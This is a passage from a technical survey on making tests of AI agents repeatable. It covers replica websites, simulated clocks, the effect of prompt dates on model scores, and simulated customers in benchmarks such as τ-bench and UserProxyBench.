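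Appearance and behaviour also need different tests. One screenshot per page can reveal a wrong font, but testing behaviour requires a sequence of actions. For the return form, a tester would submit it, then check that the return appears after reloading the order and again after logging out and back in. The tester would also submit an order number that doesn't exist, because replicas often handle such cases badly. WebAnything's copy of the Cambridge Dictionary, for example, didn't show a message when a search found no word.

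### Carry-over to live websites

Several studies train a model on replicas and then test it on other websites. If it improves there, the replicas must have something useful in common with those sites.

Kar and colleagues trained the same small model separately on recorded and generated sites. The generated sites led to a better score on Online-Mind2Web, and the recordings to a slightly better one on shopping tasks (both reported in the previous section). On WebTailBench, a third live benchmark, the model scored 33.5% with generated sites and 30.2% with recordings, up from 21.8% before training. Averaged over the three benchmarks, it scored about 36% with generated sites, 34% with recordings and 25% before training. Which kind of site was used therefore mattered much less than the training itself, and mixing the two brought no further gain.

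Some of this improvement came before the model practised on replicas, when it learned from 51,700 successful runs by a larger model. Kar and colleagues also acknowledge that their generated sites still differ from real ones.

Chae and colleagues trained two small models on runs from 97 replicas, excluding websites that overlapped with the test. On 220 live tasks from Online-Mind2Web, one model improved from 13.2% to 20.5% and the other from 11.4% to 24.6%. On a shortened version of WebArena, both gained between 6 and 10 percentage points. The researchers also trained agents only on replicas of WebArena's own sites, and these agents improved on the originals too. This is a fairly direct test of whether training on a copy improves performance on the original, although WebArena's sites are themselves replicas.

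With WebAnything's sites, a small model went from 22 to 31 successes on 91 tasks in REAL, and from 16.4% to 29.7% on the revised WebArena. Both benchmarks consist of replicas, so these gains are weak evidence of how the model would perform on live websites. The model also got worse at finding information under the strict scoring, largely because of the format of its answers.

As with recorded websites, practice on a replica can help an agent even if its success rate there poorly predicts its success rate on the live site. To find out how well the two rates agree, testers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks in both places, as Guo and colleagues did for simulated APIs. Chae and colleagues argue that the gap should be small when a replica faithfully reproduces the site's functions and state changes. But that condition is hard to meet, and outsiders cannot confirm that a replica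 meets it for rules hidden on a server.

For a branch, comparing the copy with one real "defective" return, as suggested earlier for any substitute, is more informative than a high average score on unrelated websites.

### Results from a single design

A replica stays the same when the real site is redesigned, which makes runs comparable but ties the results to one design. Ishmam and Marino built TimeWarp to measure how much the design matters. It contains an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web. The data and the 231 goals are the same in every design, but the search box may move to the bottom of the page, menus change, and one version of the shop has pop-up advertisements.

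People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every design. Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, completed between 2.6% and 21.4%, depending on the design, when it worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links. When it worked from the page's HTML instead, the range was only 20.4% to 27.8%. A test on any one design would have misrepresented how well this model handles screenshots.

Training on one design can make an agent worse on others. After training on the oldest design, another model, Qwen3-4B, solved 23.0% of the tasks in it. Its score fell with each newer design, to 9.7% on the fifth, where the untrained model had solved 18.8%. After training on the first five designs, it solved about 31% of the tasks in those and 29.7% in the sixth, which it hadn't seen. All of these models are small, and larger ones may handle a redesign better.

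A tester can apply the same idea to the product return by putting two or three different sets of pages on top of one shop database. If "defective" leads to more successes than "changed my mind" in all of them, the result probably doesn't depend on where the form puts its menu. Each set needs its own prefix, because if the tester only changed the pages at step 12, the agent's context would still contain twelve steps of the old design.

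## Clocks and dates

Suppose the tester copies the agent's machine, the shop and the courier at step 12, when the time is 23:40. If the copies start at 09:00 the next morning and use the real time, the return period will be over. The tester therefore has to restore the time cₜ along with the machines. The programs in a run get the time from several places, so setting one clock is not enough.

### Where time enters a run

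Programs get the time through system calls, which are requests to the operating system, and the system keeps more than one clock. The calendar clock gives the date and time of day, and an administrator or a time service can move it forward or back. The monotonic clock counts seconds from a starting point, such as when the machine started, and never goes backwards. Programs generally use the calendar clock for dates and deadlines, and the monotonic clock to measure how long something takes. Most timeouts, such as a browser giving up on a page after thirty seconds, depend on the monotonic clock.

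On the agent's machine, a script in the shop's page may count down the hours left for a return or open a date picker at the current month. The browser uses the time to discard expired cookies and to check website certificates, which are valid only between two dates. The file system records when each file last changed, and an agent may use these times to find the newest version of its notes.

The shop's server uses the time even more. Its database may automatically fill in the creation time of each return. Login tokens expire, and one-time codes from an authenticator app usually change every thirty seconds. A scheduled job might close expired return periods at midnight.

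The language model has no clock, but its prompt often contains the current date. The agent program may add the date, or the software that prepares the prompt for the model may add it, often without the tester noticing.

### Expired sessions after a restore

Suppose the shop logs customers out after thirty minutes without activity. The copied server records that this customer was last active at 23:40. When the restored agent submits the form at 09:00, the server compares the two times and responds with the login page. The browser and server match because both were copied at the same moment, but the session has still expired. If the tester logged the agent in with a saved cookie, as WebArena does, the agent may not have a password, in which case every branch fails at its first step.

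The page's own scripts may behave inconsistently. A script can log the customer out with a fifteen-minute timer or by comparing the current date with the time of the last click. After a whole virtual machine is restored, the monotonic clock usually continues from its saved value, so a timer that had run for three minutes still has twelve left, but comparing the dates shows a gap of more than nine hours. DeltaBox restores a process on a machine that has kept running, so the monotonic clock has advanced too, and the timer may fire immediately.

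On a self-hosted copy, the tester can set sessions to last a week. This gets the agent past the login page, but the tester can no longer see how the agent handles an expired session. Longer sessions also don't extend the return period, which still ended at midnight.

### Ways to change the time

The simplest way to control the time in a test is to change it inside one program. Test libraries for many programming languages replace the function that returns the current time with one that returns a fixed value. Playwright can do the same for the scripts on a web page and advance their timers on command. This works well for testing a countdown or a date picker. But the browser itself still uses the real time for cookies and certificates, the website's server uses its own clock, and an agent that runs "date" on the command line gets the real date.

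libfaketime covers whole programs. It is a library that the tester loads into a program ahead of the standard ones. When the program calls a standard function to get the time, libfaketime's version of that function runs instead and returns the simulated time. Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *SCLATE*, used it to run agents through weeks of simulated work. They tested three agent programs, Claude Code, Codex and Hermes. The simulated date appeared in the programs' instructions to the model, in the output of commands and in the entries of two separate memory systems. Jobs that the agents had scheduled for themselves also ran at the right simulated time.

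This method works only on dynamically linked programs, which load shared libraries when they start. A statically linked program contains its own copy of the time functions, and programs written in Go often call the operating system directly. Linux also normally ignores added libraries for programs that run with another user's privileges. The operating system's own clock is unchanged, so new files are still stamped with the real date.

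A Linux time namespace gives a group of processes its own offsets for the monotonic clock and the boot-time clock, which also counts time the machine spent asleep. It leaves the calendar clock unchanged. Time namespaces are useful for restoring a process on another machine, where the monotonic clock started at a different moment. In the product return, a time namespace could stop the inactivity timer from firing at once, but the shop would still read 09:00 from the calendar clock. The tester also has to set the offsets before the first process enters the namespace, so this method can't make a clock jump during a run.

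A virtual machine offers the broadest control because the host provides its clock hardware. Setting that clock changes the time for the operating system and every program inside, so file times and database defaults agree. The tester has to switch off any time synchronization service in the machine, or it will soon restore the real time. The tester should also check the clock after restoring a snapshot, since some systems continue from the saved time and others use the host's. The clock still runs at its normal pace, so readings will differ by milliseconds between replays. Some emulators can instead calculate the time from the number of instructions executed, which gives identical readings but slows the machine considerably.

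Changing the virtual machine's time doesn't affect anything outside it. If the machine's clock were set back a year, its browser would reject the current certificates of most live websites because they wouldn't be valid yet. Calls to a commercial language model would fail for the same reason. The tester can avoid this by sending those calls through a proxy that runs outside the machine and keeps the real time.

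### Two components that disagree

A clock error is often harder to find if it affects only part of the system. Suppose the tester runs the copied shop under libfaketime, starting at 23:41. The shop's login service is dynamically linked, but its returns service is a Go program that reads the time directly from the operating system.

The agent logs in and receives a token that is valid for thirty minutes, until 00:11. It submits the return form with this token. The returns service's clock reads 09:01, so the service treats the token as expired and sends the agent back to the login page. The agent logs in again and receives a token that expires at 00:12, which the returns service also rejects. This can go on until the agent gives up or the shop locks the account. The log shows a correct password and a newly issued token each time, so the agent appears to be at fault.

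If the login service's clock is ahead of the returns service's, the shop may accept a token for hours after it should have expired. The run then succeeds, and the log contains no sign of the error.

The agent can also receive two different times without any program failing. If the shop's page shows 23:41 and the command line shows 09:01, the agent may tell the customer that the return period is over even though the form would still work. A tester can catch many of these faults by having every component report its time at the start of a branch and after each clock jump.

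### Ways for time to pass

Once all components share a clock, the tester has to decide how it moves. A frozen clock makes tests easy to repeat because the time never depends on the agent's actions or speed. It works for REAL's websites, where nothing changes by itself. But it can't test a midnight deadline. A program that waits for a certain time never continues, and records created one after another all have the same timestamp, so a list sorted by time may show them in any order.

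*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) keeps upcoming events in a queue ordered by time. The benchmark has 800 assistant tasks on a simulated phone with apps for email, shopping, taxis and the like, plus variants with added noise or several agents. It runs on a platform called ARE, which manages the queue. An event can have a fixed time, follow another event after a set delay, or depend on a condition. For example, a taxi company can cancel a ride only if the agent has booked one.

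While the agent works, the simulated clock runs at the speed of the real one. When the agent calls a tool in order to wait, the platform jumps from event to event, so a scenario that spans several hours can run in minutes. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the platform, adds that the clock stops between turns, while the agent is waiting for the user's next message.

Developers can also branch a run in the platform's graphical interface by returning to an earlier event, editing the agent's reasoning or tool call, and continuing from there. This works because the apps keep their state within the platform, which logs every event. Froger and colleagues describe the environment as deterministic for a given initial state and random seed, but the timing of the agent's actions is also an input and can vary between runs.

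*SENTINELBENCH* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) plays back a script of timed events at an adjustable speed. In its 100 tasks, on ten imitation websites, an agent must watch for something, such as a new job advert that mentions a certain skill, and then react. An event scheduled for d seconds into the script happens after d/k real seconds, where k is the speed factor. A factor of 2 halves the waiting time, and a factor of 0.25 stretches the usual ten minutes to forty. The clock starts only when the agent opens the task's first page, so a slow browser start doesn't count against the agent.

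Speeding up the script doesn't speed up the language model. At a factor of 2, a ten-second reply uses up as much of the scenario as a twenty-second reply at normal speed. The thirty-second grace period at the end of each task doesn't scale either. It adds 5% to a ten-minute task at normal speed, but it would add 50% at a factor of 10, when the task lasts only one minute.

The speed can also change how agents compare. At normal speed, GPT-5.4 completed 68 of 100 tasks when it could only sleep for a chosen time and look again, and 75 when it had a tool that watched the page for it. With the tasks stretched to forty minutes, it completed 56 and 69. Neither drop is conclusive with only 100 tasks. The effect on cost is clearer. The median cost per task rose from $1.17 to $4.65 with sleeping and from $0.23 to $0.48 with the watching tool. A test that shortens the waits would hide most of the cost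 difference between the two setups.

SCLATE's hybrid clock runs at normal speed while the agent or a background job is working, and jumps to the next event when neither is. Unlike Gaia2's clock, it jumps without the agent calling a special tool. Jung and colleagues rejected an ordinary event queue because it can move time forward while the agent's tools are still running, so a program with a ten-second timeout could fail after one real second.

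| Clock | While the model generates a reply | While the agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Stands still | Stands still |
| Gaia2's event queue | Runs at normal speed by default | Jumps from event to event after the agent calls a waiting tool |
| SentinelBench's scaled playback | Runs at k times normal speed | Runs at k times normal speed |
| SCLATE's hybrid clock | Runs at normal speed | Jumps to the next event once nothing is working |

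### Inside SCLATE's loop

SCLATE tests agents that work over many days and keep memories between sessions. Both the benchmark and the agent can schedule events. The benchmark might schedule a new task for ten in the morning, and the agent's memory system might schedule a clean-up for two at night. One scheduler handles all of them by repeating four steps:

1. It records the simulated time, the state of the simulated world, the agent's recent actions, the grading results and the events that have already happened.
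2. It checks each source of events for its next one. A source may have none yet, for example because its event depends on a message that the agent hasn't sent.
3. If anything is working, it advances the clock by the real time that has passed and picks the earliest event that is now due. If nothing is working, it picks the earliest event of all and moves the clock straight to it.
4. It carries out the event, adds it to the record and collects any changes in the world and in the agent.

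The loop ends when nothing is working and no source has another event.

In the product return, the agent might ask the customer at 23:41 whether the grinder was loud from the first day. The scenario schedules the reply for six minutes later, and since nothing else happens in between, the clock jumps to 23:47. The agent then takes ninety seconds to read the reply and fill in the form, while the clock runs to 23:48:30. If the agent takes much longer, the clock reaches midnight while it is still working, and the shop's job closes the return period.

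Jung and colleagues used this clock for MetaClaw, a benchmark with 346 tasks spread over 30 working days, or 40 calendar days. In one run they traced in detail, the 40 days took 11.0 real hours. The clock's 70 jumps skipped a total of 39.5 days and took 22 seconds altogether. At the end of one working day, for example, the clock jumped 15.6 hours to the nightly clean-up of the agent's memory, ran normally for the one second this took, and then jumped to the next morning. The traced run was slower than the median of all 100 runs, which was 5.9 hours.

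A test of whether the new scheduler affected results used 50 Gaia2 scenarios, each run seven times on Gaia2's own software, seven times on SCLATE without jumps and seven times on SCLATE with jumps, for 1,050 runs in total. The agent was Hermes with Claude Haiku 4.5. All three versions delivered every scheduled event in the same order, with a median delay of under a second and a maximum of two seconds. The success rates overlapped, and runs on SCLATE and Gaia2's software disagreed with each other about as often as two runs on the same software did.

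This is good evidence that the jumps don't change results much, though it can't rule out a small effect. Each success rate came from 175 runs, so the standard error of the difference between two rates could be about five percentage points, and repeated runs of the same scenario make that difference even less certain. The researchers also had to change how Gaia2 ends and scores a run. Its original software ended each run at the agent's first message to the user, which in this setup made every run of the time-sensitive scenarios fail.

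SCLATE can save and restore the files of the agent and its memory system, mainly to carry them from one session to the next. A branch also needs the scheduler's state. If the customer's reply is due six minutes after the agent's question, the scheduler has to record when the agent asked the question. A copy made two minutes after the question without this record might restart the six-minute wait or never send the reply. The copy must also include the list of past events, or the shop may send the same notice twice.

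### Server load and the events a branch meets

Gaia2 (by default), SentinelBench and SCLATE all let the clock run while the model generates its reply. At normal speed, the time at the next step is

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + Lₜ + dₜ

where Lₜ is the time the model takes to reply and dₜ is the time the action takes. Lₜ depends partly on the length of the reply, but also on how many other people are using the model's servers. The tester can restore everything else exactly and still not control this term.

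Suppose a branch reaches 23:58 with two replies to go before the agent submits the form. If each reply takes 25 seconds, the agent submits the form at 23:58:50 and the shop accepts it. If the servers are busy and each reply takes 70 seconds, the agent submits the same form at 00:00:20 and the shop refuses it. The environment is therefore not exactly repeatable, and it is statistically repeatable only while the distribution of reply times stays the same.

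If the tester starts fifty branches at once and the provider slows them down, more of them will miss the deadline than if they had run one at a time. Alternating "defective" and "changed my mind" branches, as when testing on a live website, spreads the delay about equally across both kinds.

Froger and colleagues reran Gaia2's time-sensitive tasks without counting the time the model took to generate replies. Success rates rose from 8.1% to 26.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 0% to 34.4% for GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting, both 2025 models. A change in server load alters only part of the delay that this test removed, so load will usually have a smaller effect. Jung and colleagues note that their Gaia2 scores partly reflect the speed of the servers they used, and Maldaner and colleagues advise against comparing reaction times across models for this reason.

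Even without a deadline, timing can change what the model reads at each step. In one of SCLATE's Gaia2 runs, four events happened within about 1.2 seconds. The agent started on the first, and the notices of the other three waited about seven seconds, until its next tool call finished. If that call had finished sooner, the agent might have received only some of them at that step. Notices commonly arrive in the middle of a turn, as 36% did in the Gaia2 runs with Claude Code.

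A tester can remove the effect of server load on the clock by stopping it during each reply and then advancing it by an amount based on the reply's length, such as two seconds plus a fiftieth of a second per token. Froger and colleagues similarly deal with outages and rate limits by pausing the simulation while the model responds, then moving the clock forward by a simulated generation time.

A calculated delay makes branches easier to compare but is less realistic, because a real customer waits as long as the servers take. If the test should also measure speed, the tester can record real reply times on several days and draw the delays from them with a fixed seed. It also helps to log how close each action came to the next deadline. A return submitted nine minutes before midnight would have gone through on a slower server too, but one submitted five seconds before midnight might not have.

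### The date in the model's prompt

Many open language models come with a chat template, code that arranges the instructions and messages into the text the model reads. Some templates add the current date near the top. If a tester saves a conversation at 23:40 and resumes it after midnight, the template may insert a different date even though the rest of the saved text is the same.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured how much changing the date affects six open models on four benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions and programming. The tasks didn't depend on the date. The software always chose the most probable token, and repeating a run with the same date gave exactly the same text, so any difference between runs with different dates came from the date.

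Six models each answered 96 questions per benchmark under nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Between two of these dates, a median of 6.6% of the questions, or about six out of 96, switched between correct and incorrect. Between consecutive days, the median was 4.3%, about the same as after a change in batch size. Most of the switches cancelled out, so the scores changed much less, by a median of 2.3 percentage points and at most 5.0. The wording was more sensitive to the date than the score was, and it changed in more than half of the answers for five of the six models.

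On average, 15.9% of answers switched for SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, and 2.7% for the much larger Mistral Small. The researchers also searched for the most disruptive dates. A date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the knowledge questions by 36.5 points, but they found no statistically significant loss for any date between 2024 and 2026. January 1, 1970, which a badly configured machine may report, had about the same effect as a random date.

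When a tester compares two branches, a change in the outcome of a single task matters more than the average score, because the tester wants to know why one run succeeded and the other failed. If the branches ran on different days, the date could be the reason, even if the agent's success rate over many tasks is the same on both days.

Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used programs and leaderboards for testing language models and found that none fixes the date by default. A few can save the full prompt, but none records the date separately in the results. They also checked 16 published papers that used models whose template puts a date in the prompt. None reported that date, although 13 named the type of chip.

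Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine open models with every date in 2024. The gap between each model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7.8 on school mathematics and 4.8 on programming. The largest gap was 14.4 points, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on mathematics. These gaps are larger than the typical changes Zahran and colleagues found, partly because they compare the best and worst dates of a year instead of two arbitrary ones.

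In a test of one model on one benchmark, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that scores varied somewhat more with the date than with batch size, numerical precision or the type of chip. Rewording the instructions had the same effect on accuracy as changing the date, so the models may simply be sensitive to any change in the prompt. Testers can't solve the problem by choosing a good date, because no date was consistently better than the others.

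The researchers also ran GPT-5.1, a commercial model, on seven consecutive days in December 2025. OpenAI's servers add the date to the model's prompt, where customers can't change it. Scores varied by up to four percentage points over the week, while two runs on the same day always gave the same score. But the researchers could only change the date by waiting for the next day, so other changes to the service may have contributed.

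These results come mostly from small open models answering short questions, and neither study ran an agent. An agent's run contains many replies, each of which depends on the earlier ones, so a small difference has more chances to grow. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a hint of this when step-by-step reasoning made Llama 3.1 8B's answers more sensitive to the date. But an agent can also correct a bad step after seeing the result. It is still unknown how much the date changes an agent's success rate.

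Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the prompt where possible, and otherwise fixing and reporting it. An agent that has to meet a return deadline needs a date, so the tester should supply the simulated one. With an open model, the tester can pass this date to the template. With a commercial model that adds its own date, the tester can only state the simulated date in the instructions, and the prompt may then contain two different dates. Running all branches on the same real day at least keeps the added date the same.

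### Information from after the simulated date

Even with every clock set to 23:40, an agent that can search the live web can find pages published later. Suppose the maker of the grinder announces at 08:00 the next morning that one production batch is unusually loud because of a faulty bearing. If the tester resumes the run at 09:00, the agent may find this notice, possibly dated a day ahead of its own clock, and choose "defective" more confidently than it could have the evening before.

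Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had to prevent such leaks in *FUTURESIM* because their agents predict the news. Each agent starts on a simulated 24 December 2025 and forecasts answers to 330 questions about events in the first three months of 2026. The clock moves only when the agent chooses to go to the next day. The agent can then search the newly added articles, see how some of its earlier questions turned out and revise its other forecasts.

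The articles come from a collection of 7.36 million, sorted into folders by date. The agent can open only its own working folder and the articles up to the simulated date. Goel and colleagues also disabled web search and command-line programs that fetch web pages. They didn't use commercial search services because their date filters weren't reliable. An editor may add later events to a live news page without changing its publication date, so the researchers used saved copies, which don't change.

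GPT-5.5, the best agent in the test, answered 24.8% of the questions correctly when it received the daily news, and 17.9% when it had only the articles available at the start. An agent that could read articles from after the simulated date would probably gain much more, because some of those articles would contain the answer.

A model's training data can also include information from after the test's date. Goel and colleagues avoided this by using only questions about events after the models' training data ended. The problem doesn't arise when a tester resumes last night's product return with the same model. But if the tester reruns an old test with a newer model, its training data may cover the events in the test, and restricting the search results won't remove that information from the model.

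One recording of the news is enough for every branch in FutureSim because a forecast doesn't change what happens. Branches can run different searches and make different predictions, but the same articles appear the next day. In the product return example, the tester can also use one recording of general news, product reviews and the maker's notice for every branch. The order, the refund and the customer's messages can't come from a dated archive because they depend on what the agent does.

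## How simulated users work and how far they repeat

The customer's replies depend on what the agent asks, so a branch needs a customer who can answer questions that never came up in the first run. Testers usually use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the person the agent serves. Much of the research on simulated users builds on τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), a set of customer-service tasks.

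### The hidden instruction in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

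The simulated customer opens with a request. At each step the agent either calls a tool or writes a message. The user model sees the messages but not the tool calls or their results. For each reply, the software gives the user model the instruction and the whole conversation so far, then samples a new message from it. The run ends when the user model outputs an agreed stop signal. The agent can take at most 30 actions.

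A program then compares the final database with the one expected for the task and checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer asked for. In Mei Davis's case, the only change to the database should be the return of the water bottle, and the messages must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent can take any steps and use any wording, so it can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by filing the return without asking her to confirm it.

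The scoring works only if the instruction allows a single correct outcome. If the instruction doesn't name a payment method, the user model may ask for the refund on a gift card in one run and on a credit card in another, and the final database from one of those runs will count as wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore revised each instruction after trial runs. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks with few or no successes.

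For the product return, the instruction might state that the customer owns order 5512, that the grinder has been very loud since the first day, and that the box is open but nothing is missing. The customer wants a full refund and doesn't know that the reason for the return affects the fee. At the end of the test, the expected database contains one return with the reason "defective" and no fee.

The simulated customer's state, uₜ in the first section, consists of the instruction and the conversation. Unlike a real customer's memory, both are text that the tester can copy at step 12, so every branch can start with a customer who remembers the same twelve steps and hasn't yet heard about the fee.

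Facts that appear in neither text can still differ between branches. If the instruction doesn't say when the noise began, the user model may write "from the first day" in one branch and "since last week" in another. The tester should put every fact that could affect the result into the instruction and tell the model to treat anything else as unknown.

### Users who can act

In τ-bench the customer can only talk, but *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a phone company whose customers can also operate a simulated phone. The user model has 30 tools for this, including ones that switch off airplane mode and reinsert the SIM card. The agent can change the company's records but can't operate the phone, so it has to tell the customer what to do.

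In one task, the phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent asks the customer to switch off airplane mode. The user model calls a tool to do this, and ordinary code changes the phone's state and returns the new status. The user model then reports that there is still no signal, so the agent has to find the loose SIM card. At the end, a program checks whether the phone is connected.

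Giving instructions to a customer is harder for agents than doing the work themselves. Two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, solved 18 and 25 percentage points more tasks, respectively, when they controlled the phone directly and had a written description of the problem.

Code now determines part of what the customer reports, which makes the test more repeatable. The same action on the same phone state gives the same result, although the user model may word it differently. To branch such a test, the tester has to copy the phone's state along with the conversation and the company's database. A simulated grinder could work the same way. A tool would switch it on and return the noise level, so the customer wouldn't describe a loud motor in one branch and a quiet one in the next.

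The prompt for the user model also became stricter. It instructs the model to reveal information gradually, invent nothing, and use a tool only when the agent asks. Besides the stop signal, the model can signal a transfer to another agent or a conversation that the instruction doesn't cover. The last signal is useful in a branch because it shows the tester that the agent has gone beyond what the simulated user was prepared for.

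Sierra, the company behind the earlier versions, released the current one, *𝜏³-Bench*, in March 2026. It adds voice conversations and a bank whose agents have to search 698 internal documents, and it corrects many of the older tasks after outside audits. Harbor's package, *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), contains 375 tasks for the shop, the airline, the phone company and the bank. The corrections matter when comparing scores because 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in their scoring or description, according to Princeton University's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*. A failure on one of those tasks may not be the fault of the agent or the simulated user.

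### The chance that every attempt succeeds

A shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can keep the attempt that works, but a customer usually gets only one attempt.

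If the tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

Suppose the agent attempts the grinder return eight times and succeeds six times. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 ways to choose four of the six successful ones. The estimate of pass^4 for this task is therefore 15/70, or about 0.21, although the agent succeeds in 75% of its runs. If it also completes another task in all eight runs, its average pass^4 over the two tasks is about 0.61. A different agent that succeeds seven times out of eight on each task has the same overall success rate, 87.5%, but a pass^4 of 0.50.

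In the original study, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. The model is old, but any agent that succeeds inconsistently on many tasks can show a similar drop.

Both the agent model and the simulated user model can vary between "independent attempts". Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the user's to 1, so the deliberate variation came from the user. Barres and colleagues set both temperatures to 0 and still found that pass^k fell as k rose. A likely reason is small differences in the servers' calculations, described in the first section.

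Suppose agent A succeeds whenever the customer's last message mentions that the noise began on the first day, which happens in half of all runs, and otherwise fails. Agent B succeeds half the time whatever the customer writes. Both have a pass^1 of 0.50 and a pass^2 of 0.25, so pass^k can't distinguish them, even though agent A needs to learn to ask when the noise began and agent B is unreliable even with the same information.

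Branching can reveal a difference between agents A and B. The tester saves several runs just after the customer's last message and starts two continuations from each. Both continuations succeed in half of the pairs with agent A, but in only a quarter with agent B.

### When a recorded reply no longer fits

A recorded conversation contains replies only to the questions the agent asked in that run. If the agent asks about the noise in a new branch, it may receive an answer about the box, as with the recorded chat messages described earlier. The agent will probably notice the mismatch and ask again.

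A recorded reply that seems to fit can do more damage. In the first run, the agent asked whether it should file the return despite the fee, and the customer replied, "Yes, please." In the branch, the agent asks whether it should exchange the grinder. The recorded "Yes, please" would approve an exchange the customer never wanted. τ-bench's shop policy requires the customer's explicit consent before any change to the database, so a reused "yes" can change which write the agent makes.

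In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) turn a completed conversation with a person into instructions about that person's behaviour and style. A language model then uses these instructions to play a similar customer in a new run of the same task. It writes its own replies, which avoids replaying an answer to a question the agent didn't ask, but the new replies will differ from the recorded ones.

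A tester who uses this method for a branch should derive the instructions only from the steps before the branch point. A complete recording of the product return includes the customer's annoyance about the fee, so a persona based on it might be annoyed before the agent has submitted anything.

### Ways to produce the next reply

A scripted user sends a fixed list of messages in order, so it repeats exactly but does not adapt to what the agent writes. This works for simulating a customer who sends one request and later a reminder, and for replaying the part of a conversation before the branch point.

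A rule-based user is a program that recognises the type of question and looks up the answer. Many simulated users for dialogue systems worked this way before language models. If the agent asks when the noise began, the program returns "from the first day" in every branch. Recognising the question is the difficult part. A rule that looks for the word "noise" may miss "Has it always sounded like that?" and return a stock phrase such as "I don't understand". If a language model classifies the questions, it has to classify the same question the same way each time for the answers to repeat.

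The tester can also cache a language model's replies. The cache key should contain the instruction, the whole conversation and, if the user has tools, their results. A branch with the same history as an earlier run then gets the same reply. But agents rarely word a message identically twice, and once one message differs, every later history differs too. Ignoring small differences in wording produces more matches, but it risks returning a reply such as "Yes, please" to the wrong question. If fifty branches all receive one stored reply, the tester can measure how much the agent varies after that reply, but not how it would cope with other replies the customer might have given.

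Testers who run an open model on their own machines can fix its random seed. The model then gives the same reply whenever the history is the same, even to questions that nobody has asked before. This requires the precautions from the first section, such as using one type of chip and calculations that don't depend on the batch size. As with a stateful fake, the tester also has to save the state of the random-number generator at the branch point, or compute each turn's seed from the turn number.

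Even with a fixed seed, the simulated customer can behave differently in different branches. If the agent writes "Was it loud from the start?" in one branch and "Was it noisy from the start?" in another, the user model may give a one-word answer to one and a long complaint to the other. Each reply repeats exactly when the same question is replayed, but the two replies can still differ for reasons unrelated to the agent's choice.

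The most common method is to generate a new reply from the simulated user each time while keeping the instruction and the shared conversation the same. This also works with commercial models. The replies vary but follow the same distribution, so the tester needs several branches of each kind to average out the differences.

| Source of the reply | Repeatability | After a new question |
|---|---|---|
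| Script | Exact | The next line, whether or not it fits |
| Rules | Exact | A fitting answer if a rule covers the question, otherwise a stock phrase |
| Cache | Exact for stored histories | A miss |
| Self-hosted model with fixed seed | Exact on an unchanged system | A new reply that repeats |
| Fresh samples from a model | Statistical while the model stays the same | A new reply that may vary |

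A tester can combine these methods, for example by using the recorded messages up to step 12, rules for facts such as the order number, and fresh samples for everything else.

### Changes to a hosted user model

Fresh samples are repeatable only while the provider keeps the model unchanged. If an update makes the simulated customer more talkative, it may mention the first day without being asked, and the agent's success rate will rise even though the agent hasn't changed. Using a dated model version reduces this risk until the provider withdraws that version.

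After a provider withdraws the model that plays the user, the tester can still read the old conversations and replay cached replies, but new branches can't get new replies from that model. Another model can continue the conversation from step 12, because the history is only text, but the customer's tone and habits may then change halfway through. If the tester ran "changed my mind" with the old model and runs "defective" with the new one, a difference in results may come from the different reason or the different model. The tester needs to run both sets again with the new model. An open model avoids the problem as long as the tester keeps its weights, the software and suitable hardware.

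The user model can also change when no model has been withdrawn, because it is a setting in the testing software. Yao and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, while the example command in the benchmark's original code, Sierra's *tau bench*, uses GPT-4o. Two studies can therefore report results on the same tasks with different simulated customers. To make scores comparable, testers have to report the version, temperature and prompt of both the user model and the agent.

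### UserProxyBench

Because every score depends on the simulated user, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested simulated users in *UserProxyBench*. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models each play the customer once in each of the 375 tasks.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria based on the user's instructions, such as not giving a phone number before the agent asks for it, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed them. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the customer. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulated user met every criterion. With an average of 5.7 criteria per task, even a user that meets each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 84%.

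The table shows averages over the four companies. The cost covers only the simulated user.

| Model playing the customer | Cost per conversation | Fidelity score | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.184 | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.056 | 86.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | $0.025 | 61.2% | 77.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.018 | 84.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.015 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
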